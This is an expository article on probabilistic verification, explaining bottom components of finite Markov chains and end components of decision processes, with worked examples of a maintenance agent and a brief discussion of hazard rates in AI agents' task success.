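# When eventual violation is certain: end components in finite Markov chains and decision processes

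## Markov chains, decision processes and the question of eventual violation

A Markov chain models a system that moves at random from state to state, where the chances of the next move depend only on the current state. In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent also picks an action in each state, and the action determines the chances of the next move. Engineers use both to model communication protocols, robots and other systems in which parts fail or messages get lost. Probabilistic model checking is the automatic analysis of such models. Its first algorithms date from the 1980s and, according to Kwiatkowska and Parker's *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, dealt only with properties that hold with probability one or zero.

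One of the simplest of these properties is whether a system ever enters a bad state, meaning a state that its requirement forbids. The first visit to a bad state is a violation. If the system runs forever, a violation may be certain, impossible, or somewhere in between. In a model with finitely many states, whether it is certain depends only on which moves are possible, so a move with probability one half counts the same as a move with probability one in a trillion.

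### Chains and infinite runs

A finite Markov chain consists of a finite set of states, an initial state, and, for every pair of states s and t, the probability P(s, t) that a system in s will be in t one step later. For each s, these probabilities add up to 1 over all t. A state with P(s, s) = 1 is called absorbing, because a system that enters it stays there.

Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give an example of a three-state chain in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*. From s0 the chain always moves to s1. From s1 it returns to s0 with probability 0.7 or moves to s2 with probability 0.3. From s2 it returns to s0 or stays put, each with probability 0.5. The probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities of its moves, so a run from s0 begins s0, s1, s2, s0 with probability 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

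The product of the transition probabilities along an infinite run is usually zero, so adding up these products over individual runs does not generally give the probability of an event. The standard remedy is to assign probabilities to sets of runs instead. All the infinite runs that begin with a given finite path form a "cylinder", which is given the probability of that path. Exactly one probability measure on infinite runs agrees with all these assignments. Every run that contains a violation begins with a finite path that ends at its first bad state. There are only countably many such paths, and the probability of a violation is the sum of their probabilities.

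In the example, the probability that a run from s0 ever visits s2 is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.7² × 0.3 + …, which equals 1. But the run that alternates between s0 and s1 forever never visits s2, and each of its moves is possible. Its probability is the limit of 0.7^n, which is zero. So "almost surely", the usual term for "with probability one", is a weaker claim than "on every run". A violation can have probability one even though the graph contains infinite runs that avoid it.

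Making every bad state absorbing does not affect whether a violation occurs, because the first visit to a bad state already counts as one. The question is then whether the probability of ever reaching a bad state from a given starting state is 0, 1, or strictly between 0 and 1.

### Constant risk

The simplest case has two states, OK and Bad. At each step the system moves from OK to Bad with probability p and otherwise remains in OK. To last n steps it has to escape n times in a row, each time with probability 1 − p, so

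P(no violation in n steps) = (1 − p)^n.

For p = 0.001, the chance of survival is about 37% after 1,000 steps and about 0.005% after 10,000. Doubling the number of steps squares the survival probability. A system that has lasted 10,000 steps has the same probability p of a violation at the next step as a new one. If p = 0, a violation never occurs. For any p above zero, (1 − p)^n goes to zero as n grows, so a violation eventually occurs with probability 1, and a smaller p only delays it.

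The probability of eventual violation can be strictly between 0 and 1 only if the system can also end up in a state from which violation is impossible. Suppose there is a third state, Off, which is also absorbing and which the system enters from OK with probability q at each step. The violation probability is now the sum of (1 − p − q)^n × p over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, which equals p/(p + q). It therefore depends on the relative sizes of p and q, and is one half when q = p and one tenth when q = 9p. But any q above zero, even one far smaller than p, makes violation less than certain.

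Constant risk is an assumption that may not hold for real systems. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tested it on AI agents, using success rates that the research organisation METR had measured on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. Task length is measured by the time a human needs for the task. If risk is constant, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or about 0.32, of that half-life. METR's estimate of this ratio for the best model at the time was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

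Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible family of survival curves (the Weibull family) and found that, for every model, risk falls as the task proceeds. Zhao (2026) objects in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such curves cannot show that risk falls within a task. If each task has its own constant risk, high for some and low for others, the successes at long task lengths come mostly from the low-risk tasks, and the pooled curve looks as if risk were falling. Some mixtures of tasks with rising risk produce the same curve. Zhao also analysed repeated runs of the same task, which do carry information about whether risk falls. No model's results clearly favoured a falling risk, though the analysis rests on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data.

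This dispute matters a good deal for the timing of failures but less for whether failure eventually occurs, since the Weibull curves also approach zero as the length grows, to the extent that they can be extrapolated. A finite Markov chain does not require constant risk. Its risk may differ from state to state, as long as the probability of each move out of a given state stays fixed.

### The support graph

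*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard term "support" for the set of outcomes to which a distribution gives non-zero probability. The support graph of a chain has the chain's states as its nodes and an edge from s to t wherever P(s, t) > 0, so it shows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities.

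This is enough to answer questions whose answer is 0 or 1. In *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (1995), Courcoubetis and Yannakakis already treated it as well known that the exact probabilities don't matter for verifying a finite chain. Their method searches the graph to sort the states into three groups: those from which the property holds with probability one, those from which it holds with probability zero, and those from which both outcomes have non-zero probability. The transition probabilities are needed only to calculate exact values for the third group.

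A six-state chain in Kwiatkowska and Parker shows that some reachability probabilities depend only on the graph, while others also depend on the transition probabilities. The example computes the probability of reaching s4 without passing through s1. This probability is 0 from s1 and s3 and 1 from s4 and s5, and all four values follow from the graph alone. The values for the remaining two states come from a pair of linear equations, which give 0.8 for s0 and 8/9 for s2. If the probability of moving from s0 to s1 rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and the probability of moving from s0 to s2 falls by the same amount, the value for s0 drops to about 0.71. The four states at 0 and 1 keep their values, as they would under any change that neither adds nor removes a transition.

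Graph search is worth keeping separate from numerical computation because numerical methods often stop when successive estimates barely differ, which does not guarantee accuracy. In a small decision process that Forejt and colleagues work through, the method stops at 0.74849 because the estimates change by less than 0.001 between rounds, but the true value is 0.75, so the error is larger than the threshold. An error of that size can hide the difference between a violation probability of 1 and one of 0.999, whereas a graph search returns an exact answer.

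Whether eventual violation is certain in a Markov chain depends on the bottom components of its graph, which are sets of mutually reachable states that no transition leaves. Their counterparts in decision processes are end components, in which an agent can choose to stay for ever.

### Decision processes and policies

An MDP has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. Each state s has at least one available action, and each available action a has a probability distribution δ(s, a) over next states. At each step, the agent picks an action a available in the current state s, and the next state is drawn from δ(s, a). A Markov chain is an MDP in which every state has exactly one available action.

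Who or what makes the choice depends on the application. According to Forejt and colleagues, the choice may belong to a controller that the designer can program or to an environment whose behaviour is unknown, or it may represent the unpredictable order in which parallel processes take their turns. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis consider this last case. They use the term scheduler, and count a program as correct only if it meets its specification with probability one under every scheduler. Adversary, scheduler, strategy and policy are all names for the same mathematical object.

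A policy takes the history of states and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the actions available now. Once the policy is fixed, no free choice remains, and the cylinder construction gives a probability for every event of interest.

A policy is memoryless if it looks only at the current state. Write π(s, a) for the probability that it picks a in s. The MDP then collapses into an ordinary Markov chain on the same states, the induced chain, with

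P(s, t) = Σ π(s, a) × δ(s, a)(t), where the sum runs over the actions a available in s.

A policy with memory also induces a Markov chain, but a larger one. If the memory is bounded, such as a counter that runs up to ten, each state of the chain combines a state of the MDP with a state of the memory, so the chain is still finite. If the policy depends on the whole history, each state of the chain is a history. There are infinitely many histories, so theorems about finite chains do not automatically apply.

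When an agent chooses the actions, there are two questions about eventual violation. The first is whether a violation is almost sure under every policy, so that the agent cannot prevent it. The second is whether a violation is almost sure under some policy, so that the agent could bring it about. The first question matters to a designer who controls the agent, and both matter to one who does not trust it.

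The support graph also needs a small addition for MDPs. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024) uses the usual definition, in which there is an edge from s to t if at least one action in s leads to t with non-zero probability. This graph does not show which edges belong to the same action, and an agent that takes an action cannot rule out any of its possible outcomes. Each edge therefore has to be labelled with its action, and all edges with the same label out of a state must be kept or removed together.

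### A maintenance agent

Consider an agent that services a machine, one job after another, with no final job. It has five states. Idle means the agent is between jobs, Working means a job is under way, Degraded means the last job left a fault behind, and Parked means the agent has shut down for good. The fifth state, Bad, is the only bad one.

| State | Action | Next state (probability) |
|---|---|---|
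| Idle | start | Working (1) |
| Working | careful | Idle (0.9), Degraded (0.1) |
| Working | fast | Idle (0.999), Bad (0.001) |
| Degraded | repair | Idle (0.99), Bad (0.01) |
| Parked | stay | Parked (1) |
| Bad | stay | Bad (1) |

The agent comes in three variants.

- **Variant A** is the table as it stands. Parked exists, but no action leads there from any other state. The agent cannot wait in Idle either, since "start" is the only action on offer.
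- **Variant B** adds an action "park" in Idle and in Degraded, which leads to Parked with probability 1.
- **Variant C** is variant B with a perfect repair: "repair" leads from Degraded to Idle with probability 1. The fast way of working keeps its risk.

In variant A the agent has a real choice only in Working, so we can describe a memoryless policy by the probability c that the agent works carefully there. In the induced chain, Working leads to Idle with probability 0.999 − 0.099c, to Degraded with probability 0.1c, and to Bad with probability 0.001(1 − c). For c = 0.5, these probabilities are 0.9495, 0.05 and 0.0005.

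The infinitely many values of c give only three support graphs. Every c strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same graph, with all three edges out of Working. Setting c = 1 removes the edge from Working to Bad, and setting c = 0 removes the edge from Working to Degraded.

A job in variant A starts in Idle and ends when the agent either returns to Idle or enters Bad. If the agent always works fast, the job ends in Bad with probability 0.001. The probability is the same if it always works carefully, because it must then enter Degraded and botch the repair to reach Bad, which has probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Any mixture of the two also gives 0.001. Their graphs differ, however, because fast work can lead directly from Working to Bad, while careful work can lead there only through Degraded, the state where variants B and C change what the agent can do.

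## Bottom components: how a chain's graph settles whether violation is certain

When the maintenance agent follows a fixed memoryless policy, the decision process becomes a finite Markov chain. The chain almost surely ends up in a part of its graph that it cannot leave. A violation is certain if and only if every such part it can reach contains a bad state.

### Strongly connected and bottom components

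One state can reach another if the support graph has a path from the first to the second. Every state counts as reaching itself. A set of states is strongly connected if each of its states can reach every other without leaving the set, and a strongly connected component is a strongly connected set that is not part of a larger one. Every state belongs to exactly one component, because if two components shared a state, their states could all reach each other through it, so the two would together form a larger strongly connected set. A bottom component is one that no transition leaves. An absorbing state is a bottom component by itself.

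In the three-state chain of Forejt and colleagues, each of s0, s1 and s2 can reach the other two, so the whole chain is one bottom component. If s2 is bad, and therefore absorbing, s0 and s1 can still reach each other, but they do not form a bottom component because an edge leads from s1 to s2. The only bottom component is then s2.

Every state of a finite chain can reach at least one bottom component. We can find one by starting in the state's own component and, as long as some transition leaves the current component, following it into the next. This walk can never return to a component it has left, because components that can reach each other are the same component. Since there are finitely many components, the walk must stop, and it can stop only in a component that no transition leaves, which is a bottom component.

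Etessami, in *Analysis of Probabilistic Processes and Automata Theory*, states that with probability one, a run of a finite chain eventually enters a bottom component and stays there. Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, adds that the run almost surely visits every state of that component infinitely often. For the proof, suppose a run returns infinitely often to a state t that has a transition to u with probability p > 0. It has the same chance p of taking that transition on each visit, as in the constant-risk example, so it almost surely takes the transition at least once and, by the same argument, infinitely often.

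Any run of a finite chain visits some state infinitely often. It then almost surely visits every state reachable from that one infinitely often too. The states it visits infinitely often can therefore all reach one another, and no transition leads out of them, so they form a bottom component. If a bottom component has a million states and only one is bad, every run that enters the component almost surely reaches the bad state.

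### The theorem for finite chains

Treat bad states as absorbing. For any state s of a finite chain, the following three statements are then equivalent:

- A violation is almost sure from s.
- Every bottom component that s can reach is a bad state.
- Every state that s can reach can itself reach a bad state.

The last statement depends on bad states being absorbing. Suppose a chain moves from s to Bad on its first step and then, because Bad is not absorbing, to a harmless state, where it stays. Violation is certain from s, but the statement is false because s can reach the harmless state, which cannot reach Bad.

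The proof that the two statements about the graph are equivalent doesn't use probabilities. Suppose that every bottom component reachable from s consists of a single bad state, and let t be any state that s can reach. Then t can reach some bottom component. Since s can reach that component through t, it consists of a single bad state, so t can reach a bad state. Conversely, suppose that every state reachable from s can reach a bad state, and take any bottom component that s can reach. Its states can reach a bad state, and no transition leaves the component, so the bad state lies inside it. A bad state is absorbing, so the component contains no other states.

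A violation is not certain if s can reach some state t that cannot reach a bad state. Some finite path leads from s to t, and its probability is positive because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers. The path contains no bad state, because the chain cannot leave a bad state once it enters one. If the path has probability 0.02, then with at least that probability the chain reaches t without a violation and never has one afterwards, so the probability of a violation is at most 0.98.

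It remains to show that a violation is certain if every state reachable from s can reach a bad state. Let n be the number of states and q the smallest non-zero transition probability in the chain. From any state reachable from s, a shortest path to a bad state visits no state twice, so it has at most n − 1 transitions, each with probability at least q. The chain therefore follows this path with probability at least q^(n−1). If the path has fewer than n − 1 transitions, the chain stays in the bad state for the remaining steps, because bad states are absorbing. So whatever has happened before, the next n − 1 steps lead to a bad state with probability at least q^(n−1).

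Divide the run into blocks of n − 1 steps. To avoid a violation for k blocks, the chain has to escape k times in a row, so

P(no violation in k blocks) ≤ (1 − q^(n−1))^k.

The right-hand side goes to zero as k grows, so a violation is almost sure. This is the constant-risk calculation with q^(n−1) in place of p. The actual risk may vary widely from block to block, but it is never below q^(n−1).

A finite chain has a smallest non-zero probability and a maximum length for the paths to a bad state, and the proof uses both. An infinite chain may have neither, so the theorem can fail there. The proof doesn't depend on the exact probabilities. It would still work if they changed from step to step, provided that the probability of a possible transition never fell below q. McIver and Morgan (2002), in *Almost-certain eventualities and abstract probabilities in the quantitative temporal logic qTL*,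 build a logic on this observation. Their "abstract" probabilities may vary and are known only to stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. They prove that, for a finite state space, this is enough to determine whether a system reaches a given set of states with probability one.

The criterion requires every reachable state to have some path to a bad state. An example from McIver and Morgan shows why it needs both "every" and "some". A system has the states 0, 1 and 2. From 1 and from 2 it moves to any of the three, each with non-zero probability, and once in 0 it stays there. Starting from 1, some path leads to 2, but the system is not certain to reach 2 because it may enter 0 first. Requiring only some path from the starting state would therefore give the wrong answer for 2. The system is certain to reach 0, but requiring every path to lead there would wrongly rule this out, because the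 system could in principle alternate between 1 and 2 for ever.

### Two backward searches

Katoen describes a method that handles all starting states at once. It is faster than searching for a path to a bad state separately from each state reachable from s, which would also answer the question.

1. Make every bad state absorbing.
2. Start from the bad states and go backwards along the transitions, marking every state on the way. The states that remain unmarked cannot reach a bad state.
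3. Start from the unmarked states and go backwards in the same way. The states that this second search does not find cannot reach any state from which violation is impossible.

The probability of a violation is 0 from the states that the first search leaves unmarked and, by the theorem, 1 from the states that the second search does not find. Each remaining state has a path to a bad state and a path to a state from which violation is impossible. Both paths have non-zero probability, so the probability of a violation lies strictly between 0 and 1. Each search follows each transition at most once, so the running time is linear in the size of the chain.

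Courcoubetis and Yannakakis get the same three groups by splitting the part of the graph outside the bad states into strongly connected components, which also takes linear time, and then handling each component only after everything it leads to. If no transition leaves a component, or if all those that leave go to states with probability 0, its own states have probability 0. If some transitions leave and all of them go to states with probability 1, its states have probability 1. Otherwise, their probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1. This works because the states of a component can all reach the same states, so they always belong to the same group.

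The exact values for the group in between come from linear equations. Write x(u) for the probability of a violation from u. For each state u in this group,

x(u) = Σ P(u, v) × x(v), where the sum runs over all states v,

and x(v) is already known to be 0 or 1 for every state v outside the group. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis prove that these equations have exactly one solution. Suppose there were two. They could differ only within the group, and their difference d would satisfy d = T d, where T is the matrix of transition probabilities between states of the group. Applying this k times gives d = T^k d. The entries of T^k are the probabilities of moving from one state of the group to another in k steps without leaving it. The group contains no bottom component, so the chain almost surely leaves it, the entries go to zero, and d must be zero.

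The classification has to come before the equations, because the equation for an absorbing state that is not bad is x = x, which any number satisfies. Without the first search, the equations would allow the value 1 for a state from which violation is impossible.

### Two policies for the maintenance agent

Suppose the agent in variant A always works carefully. The only transition into Bad, apart from its own loop, comes from Degraded, so the first search marks Degraded. It then follows transitions backward to mark Working and then Idle. The transitions into Idle come from Working and Degraded, which are already marked, so the search ends with only Parked unmarked. The second search starts from Parked and finds no other state, because the only transition into Parked is its own loop. So the probability of an eventual violation is 0 from Parked and 1 from Idle, Working, Degraded and Bad, even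 though the agent always works carefully.

The block argument proves that a violation is certain here, but it gives only a weak bound on how long that takes. The chain has five states and its smallest non-zero probability is 0.01, the chance that a repair goes wrong, so the argument guarantees a risk of at least 0.01^4, or one in a hundred million, for every four steps. The actual probability that a job ends in Bad is one in a thousand.

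In variant B the agent can also park. Suppose it still starts a job whenever it is idle and works carefully, but in Degraded it parks or repairs with probability one half each. Degraded then leads to Parked with probability 0.5, to Idle with probability 0.495 and to Bad with probability 0.005. The first search gives the same result as before. But the second search, which again starts from Parked, now follows transitions backward to Degraded, and from there to Working and Idle. These three states move from the group where violation has probability 1 to the group where its probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

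Let x be the probability of a violation from Degraded. If a repair takes the agent back to Idle, it carries on working until it almost surely comes to Degraded again, so the probability from Idle is also x. This gives

x = 0.005 + 0.495x, so x = 0.005/0.505 ≈ 0.0099.

The agent has about a 1% chance of ever having a violation and a 99% chance of parking first. Other non-zero numbers give other values. If the agent parks with probability r in Degraded, and a repair goes wrong with probability f, then

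x = (1 − r)f / ((1 − r)f + r).

With f = 0.01, the formula gives the following values.

| Probability of parking in Degraded | Probability of eventual violation |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.0099 |
| 0.01 | 0.497 |
| 0.0001 | 0.990 |

The value can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, but it equals 0 or 1 only when a transition disappears. At r = 0 the agent never parks, so a violation is certain. At r = 1 it never attempts a repair, and at f = 0 repairs never go wrong, so in both cases no path leads to Bad. The formula does not include the 10% chance that careful work leaves a fault behind, because that chance affects how soon the agent reaches Degraded but not what happens there.

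Katoen's example of Zeroconf, a protocol by which a new device on a home network gives itself an address, has much the same structure. The device picks one of 65,024 addresses at random and broadcasts a probe asking who is using it. If it receives a reply, it picks again. If a fixed number of probes go unanswered, it keeps the address. Probes can go unanswered even when the address is in use, so two devices may end up with the same one, which is the violation here. The chain has two bottom components, one in which the device has its own address and one in which it shares another device's. By the theorem, the device will almost surely stop picking addresses, and the probability of a violation is strictly between 0 and 1.

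The violation probability depends on how many addresses are in use, how often probes go unanswered and how many probes the device sends. If 1,000 addresses are in use and a probe to one of them goes unanswered with probability 0.1, the violation probability is about 1.6 in a million with four probes and about 1.6 in a thousand with one. The graph search gives the same result for both settings, that the probability is strictly between 0 and 1, despite the thousandfold difference. But if every address is in use, there is no transition to an address of the device's own, so the device is certain to end up sharing one. Sending more probes only delays this.

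### From terminating programs to temporal requirements

The fact that a finite chain ends up in a bottom component is older than probabilistic verification. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis cite a 1976 textbook by Kemeny and colleagues for it. In the early 1980s, computer scientists applied such facts to programs that make random choices, where the goal was usually to reach a particular state rather than to avoid it.

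Hart, Sharir and Pnueli (1983), in *Termination of Probabilistic Concurrent Programs* (first presented in 1982), studied concurrent processes that may each make random choices. They modelled each process as a Markov chain on a common set of states, with a scheduler that chooses which process runs next. The scheduler must be fair, meaning that every process runs infinitely often, but is otherwise unrestricted. For a finite state space, they gave computer-checkable necessary and sufficient conditions for the processes to reach a set of goal states almost surely under every fair scheduler. They remarked that their proof method "depends only on the topology of the transitions" and not on the values of the probabilities. If the goal states are replaced with bad states, the same conditions guarantee violation instead of termination.

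Their paper also shows limits on what randomness can achieve. For instance, even with coin tosses, no fully symmetric protocol, in which all the processes follow the same rules, can ensure both that two processes never use a shared resource at the same time and that no process waits for ever. Hart and Sharir (1985), in *Concurrent Probabilistic Programs*, then studied programs that may fail to terminate. They gave methods for computing the lowest probability of termination that a fair scheduler can cause, and characterised the programs for which this probability is always 1.

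Linear temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on the order of events, such as "every request eventually receives an answer". McIver and Morgan credit Vardi (1985), in *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs*, with showing that, as with reaching a state, the exact probabilities do not affect whether such a requirement holds with probability one.

For chains, the algorithm in the 1995 paper by Courcoubetis and Yannakakis shows why. It removes the temporal operators from a formula one at a time, replacing each with an ordinary label on the states. If part of the formula says "the system eventually reaches a bad state", the three-way classification shows from which states this is certain, impossible or neither. The algorithm splits each state of the third kind into two copies, one for the runs that will reach a bad state and one for the runs that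 will not, and adjusts the transition probabilities so that the new chain behaves like the old one. Which copies and transitions exist depends only on the old chain's graph. Once all the operators are gone, the formula is a plain statement about the current state, and the original requirement holds with probability one exactly when this statement is true in every possible initial state of the final chain.

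## End components: where an agent that chooses its actions can stay for ever

A memoryless policy turns a decision process into a finite chain, and the bottom components of that chain are where the agent can end up. These components depend on the policy. In variant C, an agent that always works carefully and never parks keeps moving among Idle, Working and Degraded for ever, so these three states form a bottom component. If it instead parks with a fixed non-zero probability whenever it is idle, the three states no longer form a bottom component, and the agent almost surely ends up in Parked.

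There are infinitely many policies, so nobody can check them one by one, and a policy that uses its whole history does not give a finite chain. In his 1997 doctoral thesis, *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, Luca de Alfaro defined end components, which depend only on the decision process, and proved that they describe the long-run behaviour of every policy.

### The definition

An end component consists of a set C of states and, for each state s in C, a non-empty set D(s) of actions available in s. It must meet two conditions.

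- It is closed: if s is in C and a is in D(s), then every state t with δ(s, a)(t) > 0 is also in C.
- It is strongly connected: using only the actions in D, the agent has a possible path from any state of C to any other.

Křetínský (2021), in *Quantitative Verification*, expresses closure as the requirement that, for each chosen action, the probabilities of the next states inside C add up to 1. A single state can be an end component only if it has an action that is certain to lead back to it, such as "stay" in Parked.

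Closure applies only to the actions in D. In variant C, the states Idle, Working and Degraded form an end component with the actions "start", "careful" and "repair", even though the agent could also park or work fast. The agent can avoid an action, but it can't control the outcome of an action it takes. Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems*, show this difference clearly by drawing choice and chance as separate nodes. Working becomes a choice node with edges to two chance nodes, one for "careful" and one for "fast". The edges out of the "careful" node lead to Idle and Degraded, and those out of the "fast" node lead to Idle and Bad. A set of nodes is closed if every edge out of its chance nodes, and at least one edge out of each of its choice nodes, leads to a node in the set.

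Without closure, the agent might be unable to stay. In variant A, "start", "careful" and "repair" also connect Idle, Working and Degraded, but a repair leads to Bad with probability 0.01, so the three states are not an end component. No smaller part of the set is one either. Degraded must be removed because its only action is "repair". Working must then be removed because "careful" can lead to Degraded and "fast" can lead to Bad. That leaves Idle with no action that stays in the set. Still, the agent may spend a long time in these three states. At a risk of one in a thousand per job, it has a 61% chance of completing 500 jobs without a violation, so an observer could easily conclude that the agent can stay there for ever.

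Without strong connectedness, the set might contain states that the agent cannot return to. In variant B, Degraded and Parked form a closed set with the actions "park" and "stay". An agent that starts in Degraded can stay in this set for ever, but it visits Degraded only once, at the start.

As with bottom components, both conditions depend only on which probabilities are zero. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that we can treat all the possible outcomes of an action as equally likely when we ask what an agent can achieve almost surely.

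### The stability theorem

According to de Alfaro's stability theorem, an agent inside an end component has a policy that keeps it there for ever and almost surely visits every state-action pair of the component infinitely often.

To prove this, let the agent choose uniformly at random from D(s) in each state s of C. This choice is memoryless and C is closed, so the policy induces a finite chain on C. Every action in D(s) has a non-zero probability, so the chain contains all the transitions that connect the states of C. C is therefore a bottom component of the chain, and the agent almost surely visits every state in it infinitely often. On each visit to s, the agent takes a given action from D(s) with the same non-zero probability, so it almost surely takes that action infinitely often too.

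The agent stays in C on every run, but it takes all the actions infinitely often only with probability one. An agent with memory doesn't have to randomise, because it can take each state's actions in turn. An agent that has no memory and doesn't randomise may miss part of the component. For example, a robot at a depot can go left or right, and always comes back to the depot. A memoryless policy that doesn't randomise sends it the same way every time. If the robot tosses a coin each time, it visits both sides infinitely often with probability one, and if it alternates, it does so on every run.

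An agent can return to a particular state t infinitely often without randomisation or memory. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis describe a scheduler that does this by following a tree of paths that lead to t. In every state of the component other than t, the agent picks an action that has some chance of bringing it one step closer to t. In t itself, it may take any action of the component. The agent may often move the wrong way, but it cannot leave the component, and from every state it has at least some fixed positive probability of following the tree all the way to t. By the block argument for finite chains, it almost surely reaches t and almost surely returns after each visit.

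### The fundamental theorem

The stability theorem shows that an agent can stay for ever in any end component it enters. Conversely, De Alfaro's fundamental theorem of end components shows that under any policy, including one that uses the whole history, the state-action pairs that the agent takes infinitely often almost surely form an end component.

Suppose that taking action a in state s leads to state t with probability p > 0. A policy may use the whole history to decide whether to take a in s again, but each time the agent does so, the next state is t with probability p, whatever the history. As in a chain, an agent that takes a in s infinitely often therefore almost surely reaches t infinitely often. The decision process has finitely many combinations of s, a and t, so with probability one this holds for all of them at once.

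The rest of the proof concerns a single run on which this is true. Let C be the set of states that the run visits infinitely often, and let D(s) be the set of actions that it takes infinitely often in s.

1. D(s) is not empty. The run visits s infinitely often and has only finitely many actions to choose from there, so it must take at least one of them infinitely often.
2. C is closed. If the run takes an action infinitely often, it visits every possible outcome of that action infinitely often.
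3. C is strongly connected. The run takes each pair outside D only finitely often, so from some time on it takes only pairs from D. After that time it still visits every state of C again and again. Between a visit to one state and a later visit to another, it follows a path that uses only actions in D.

The set C itself is not empty, because the process has only finitely many states.

An end component must include every possible outcome of each action it contains, because chance picks the outcome. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example with three nodes, in which the first leads to the second, and the second leads either back to the first or on to the third. If chance decides at the second node, a run almost surely reaches the third, but an opponent deciding there could send the run back every time. An agent could do the same, which is why an end component need not include every available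 action.

The theorem does not determine which end component a run ends up in, and a single policy may lead to different ones on different runs. Suppose that the agent in variant C always works carefully, and that on its kth visit to Idle it parks with probability 1/2^k. It parks with probability one half on the first visit, one quarter on the second, and so on. The probability that it never parks is

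(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.29.

So on about 29% of runs the agent keeps working for ever, taking "start", "careful" and "repair" infinitely often. On the other 71% it ends up in Parked and takes only "stay" from then on. In each case, the states and actions that recur infinitely often form an end component. The theorem about bottom components does not cover this policy, because the induced chain has infinitely many states and no smallest transition probability. The fundamental theorem does cover it, because its proof uses only the probabilities of each action's outcomes, which the decision process fixes, and not the probabilities with which the agent picks its actions.

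If a state-action pair belongs to no end component, then under every policy the agent almost surely takes it only finitely often. In variant C, working fast belongs to no end component because it can lead to Bad, from which no path leads back. An agent that works fast a hundred times and then stops has a 90% chance that nothing goes wrong, but the probability of working fast infinitely often is zero under every policy.

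### Forerunners

De Alfaro names two earlier versions of the idea. One is the ergodic set, which Hart and colleagues used to analyse concurrent programs. In the theory of Markov chains, "ergodic set" is an older name for a bottom component. The other is the controllably recurrent state, from Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1990), *Markov Decision Processes and Regular Events*. An agent can keep returning to such a state if it picks its actions suitably. By de Alfaro's fundamental theorem, a state belongs to an end component if some policy gives an agent a non-zero probability of visiting it infinitely often. Conversely, by the stability theorem, an agent in any state of an end component can almost surely return to that state infinitely often.

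In their 1995 paper, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis use a definition close to de Alfaro's. Like Chatterjee and colleagues, they treat choice and chance as separate kinds of state. They consider strongly connected sets of states that no chance transition leaves, excluding any single state without an edge to itself. Without this exclusion, a state in which the agent cannot remain would count as strongly connected. Requiring D(s) to be non-empty has the same effect. They use these sets to decide whether any scheduler gives a non-zero chance of visiting a marked state infinitely often, and they credit the method to Vardi and Wolper's work in the mid-1980s.

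### Bottom components and strongly connected components

In a Markov chain, the end components are exactly the bottom components. Each state has only one action, which D must include, so a set is closed only if no transition leaves it. A bottom component is closed and strongly connected by definition. Conversely, a closed, strongly connected set is a bottom component, because no outside state is reachable from it and so it cannot be part of a larger strongly connected set.

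In a decision process, an agent may be able to leave an end component whenever it chooses. Idle, Working and Degraded form an end component in variant C, but the agent can leave it by parking from Idle or Degraded. It can also leave by working fast, which leads to Bad with probability 0.001. A run of a chain that enters a bottom component never leaves it, whereas an agent stays in an end component only as long as its policy chooses actions that keep it there.

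The strongly connected components of the support graph are a poor guide to where an agent can stay for ever. Every end component lies within one of them, because its states can all reach one another. But a strongly connected component may contain no end component, as with Idle, Working and Degraded in variant A, or several separate ones. Suppose a robot has two charging docks. At either dock it can wait, or it can cross a stairwell to the other, which succeeds with probability 0.99 and otherwise ends in a fall, the bad state. The docks form a strongly connected component because each can be reached from the other. Each dock is also an end component with the action "wait", because the robot can stay there for ever by waiting. The two docks together do not form an end component, because every crossing risks a fall. The robot may cross a few times without falling, but under every policy the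 probability that it goes back and forth for ever is zero.

### Maximal end components

The number of end components in a decision process can be exponential in the size of the process, as Křetínský notes. Suppose a robot at a depot chooses among 30 stations, each of which leads straight back to the depot. The depot forms an end component with any non-empty set of stations, if we include only the actions at the depot that lead to those stations. This process has 31 states and 2^30 − 1 end components, which is more than a billion.

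Nearly all end components overlap, and when two end components (C1, D1) and (C2, D2) share a state, we can merge them. Their union contains all the states of C1 and C2, and allows an action in a state if D1 or D2 allows it there.

The union is closed because actions from D1 lead only to states in C1 and actions from D2 lead only to states in C2. It is also strongly connected, because the agent can go from any state of C1 to any state of C2 through u, and back again through u. So the union is an end component. The states that two end components share need not form an end component. For example, the depot with one station and the depot with another share only the depot, where the robot cannot remain.

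A maximal end component (MEC) is an end component contained in no larger one, where a larger one may have more states, more actions or both. Each state in an end component belongs to exactly one MEC, which is the union of all the end components that contain that state. Two different MECs cannot share a state, because their union would be an end component larger than at least one of them. A process with n states therefore has at most n MECs. The depot example has only one, which contains the depot and all 30 stations. *An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2011) describes finding all the MECs of a process as a core problem in probabilistic verification, and fast algorithms exist for it.

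A MEC can be specified by listing its states. Its actions are all those that are certain to keep the agent among these states, because adding such an action to an end component leaves it closed and strongly connected. End components that are not maximal may need their actions listed too. For example, if a state has two actions that both lead straight back to it, the state forms one end component with each action alone and a third with both, and only the third can be maximal.

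A state may also belong to no MEC, in which case the agent almost surely visits it only finitely often under every policy. The agent may still be unable to avoid it. In variant A, every run that begins in Idle goes through Working, but neither state belongs to a MEC.

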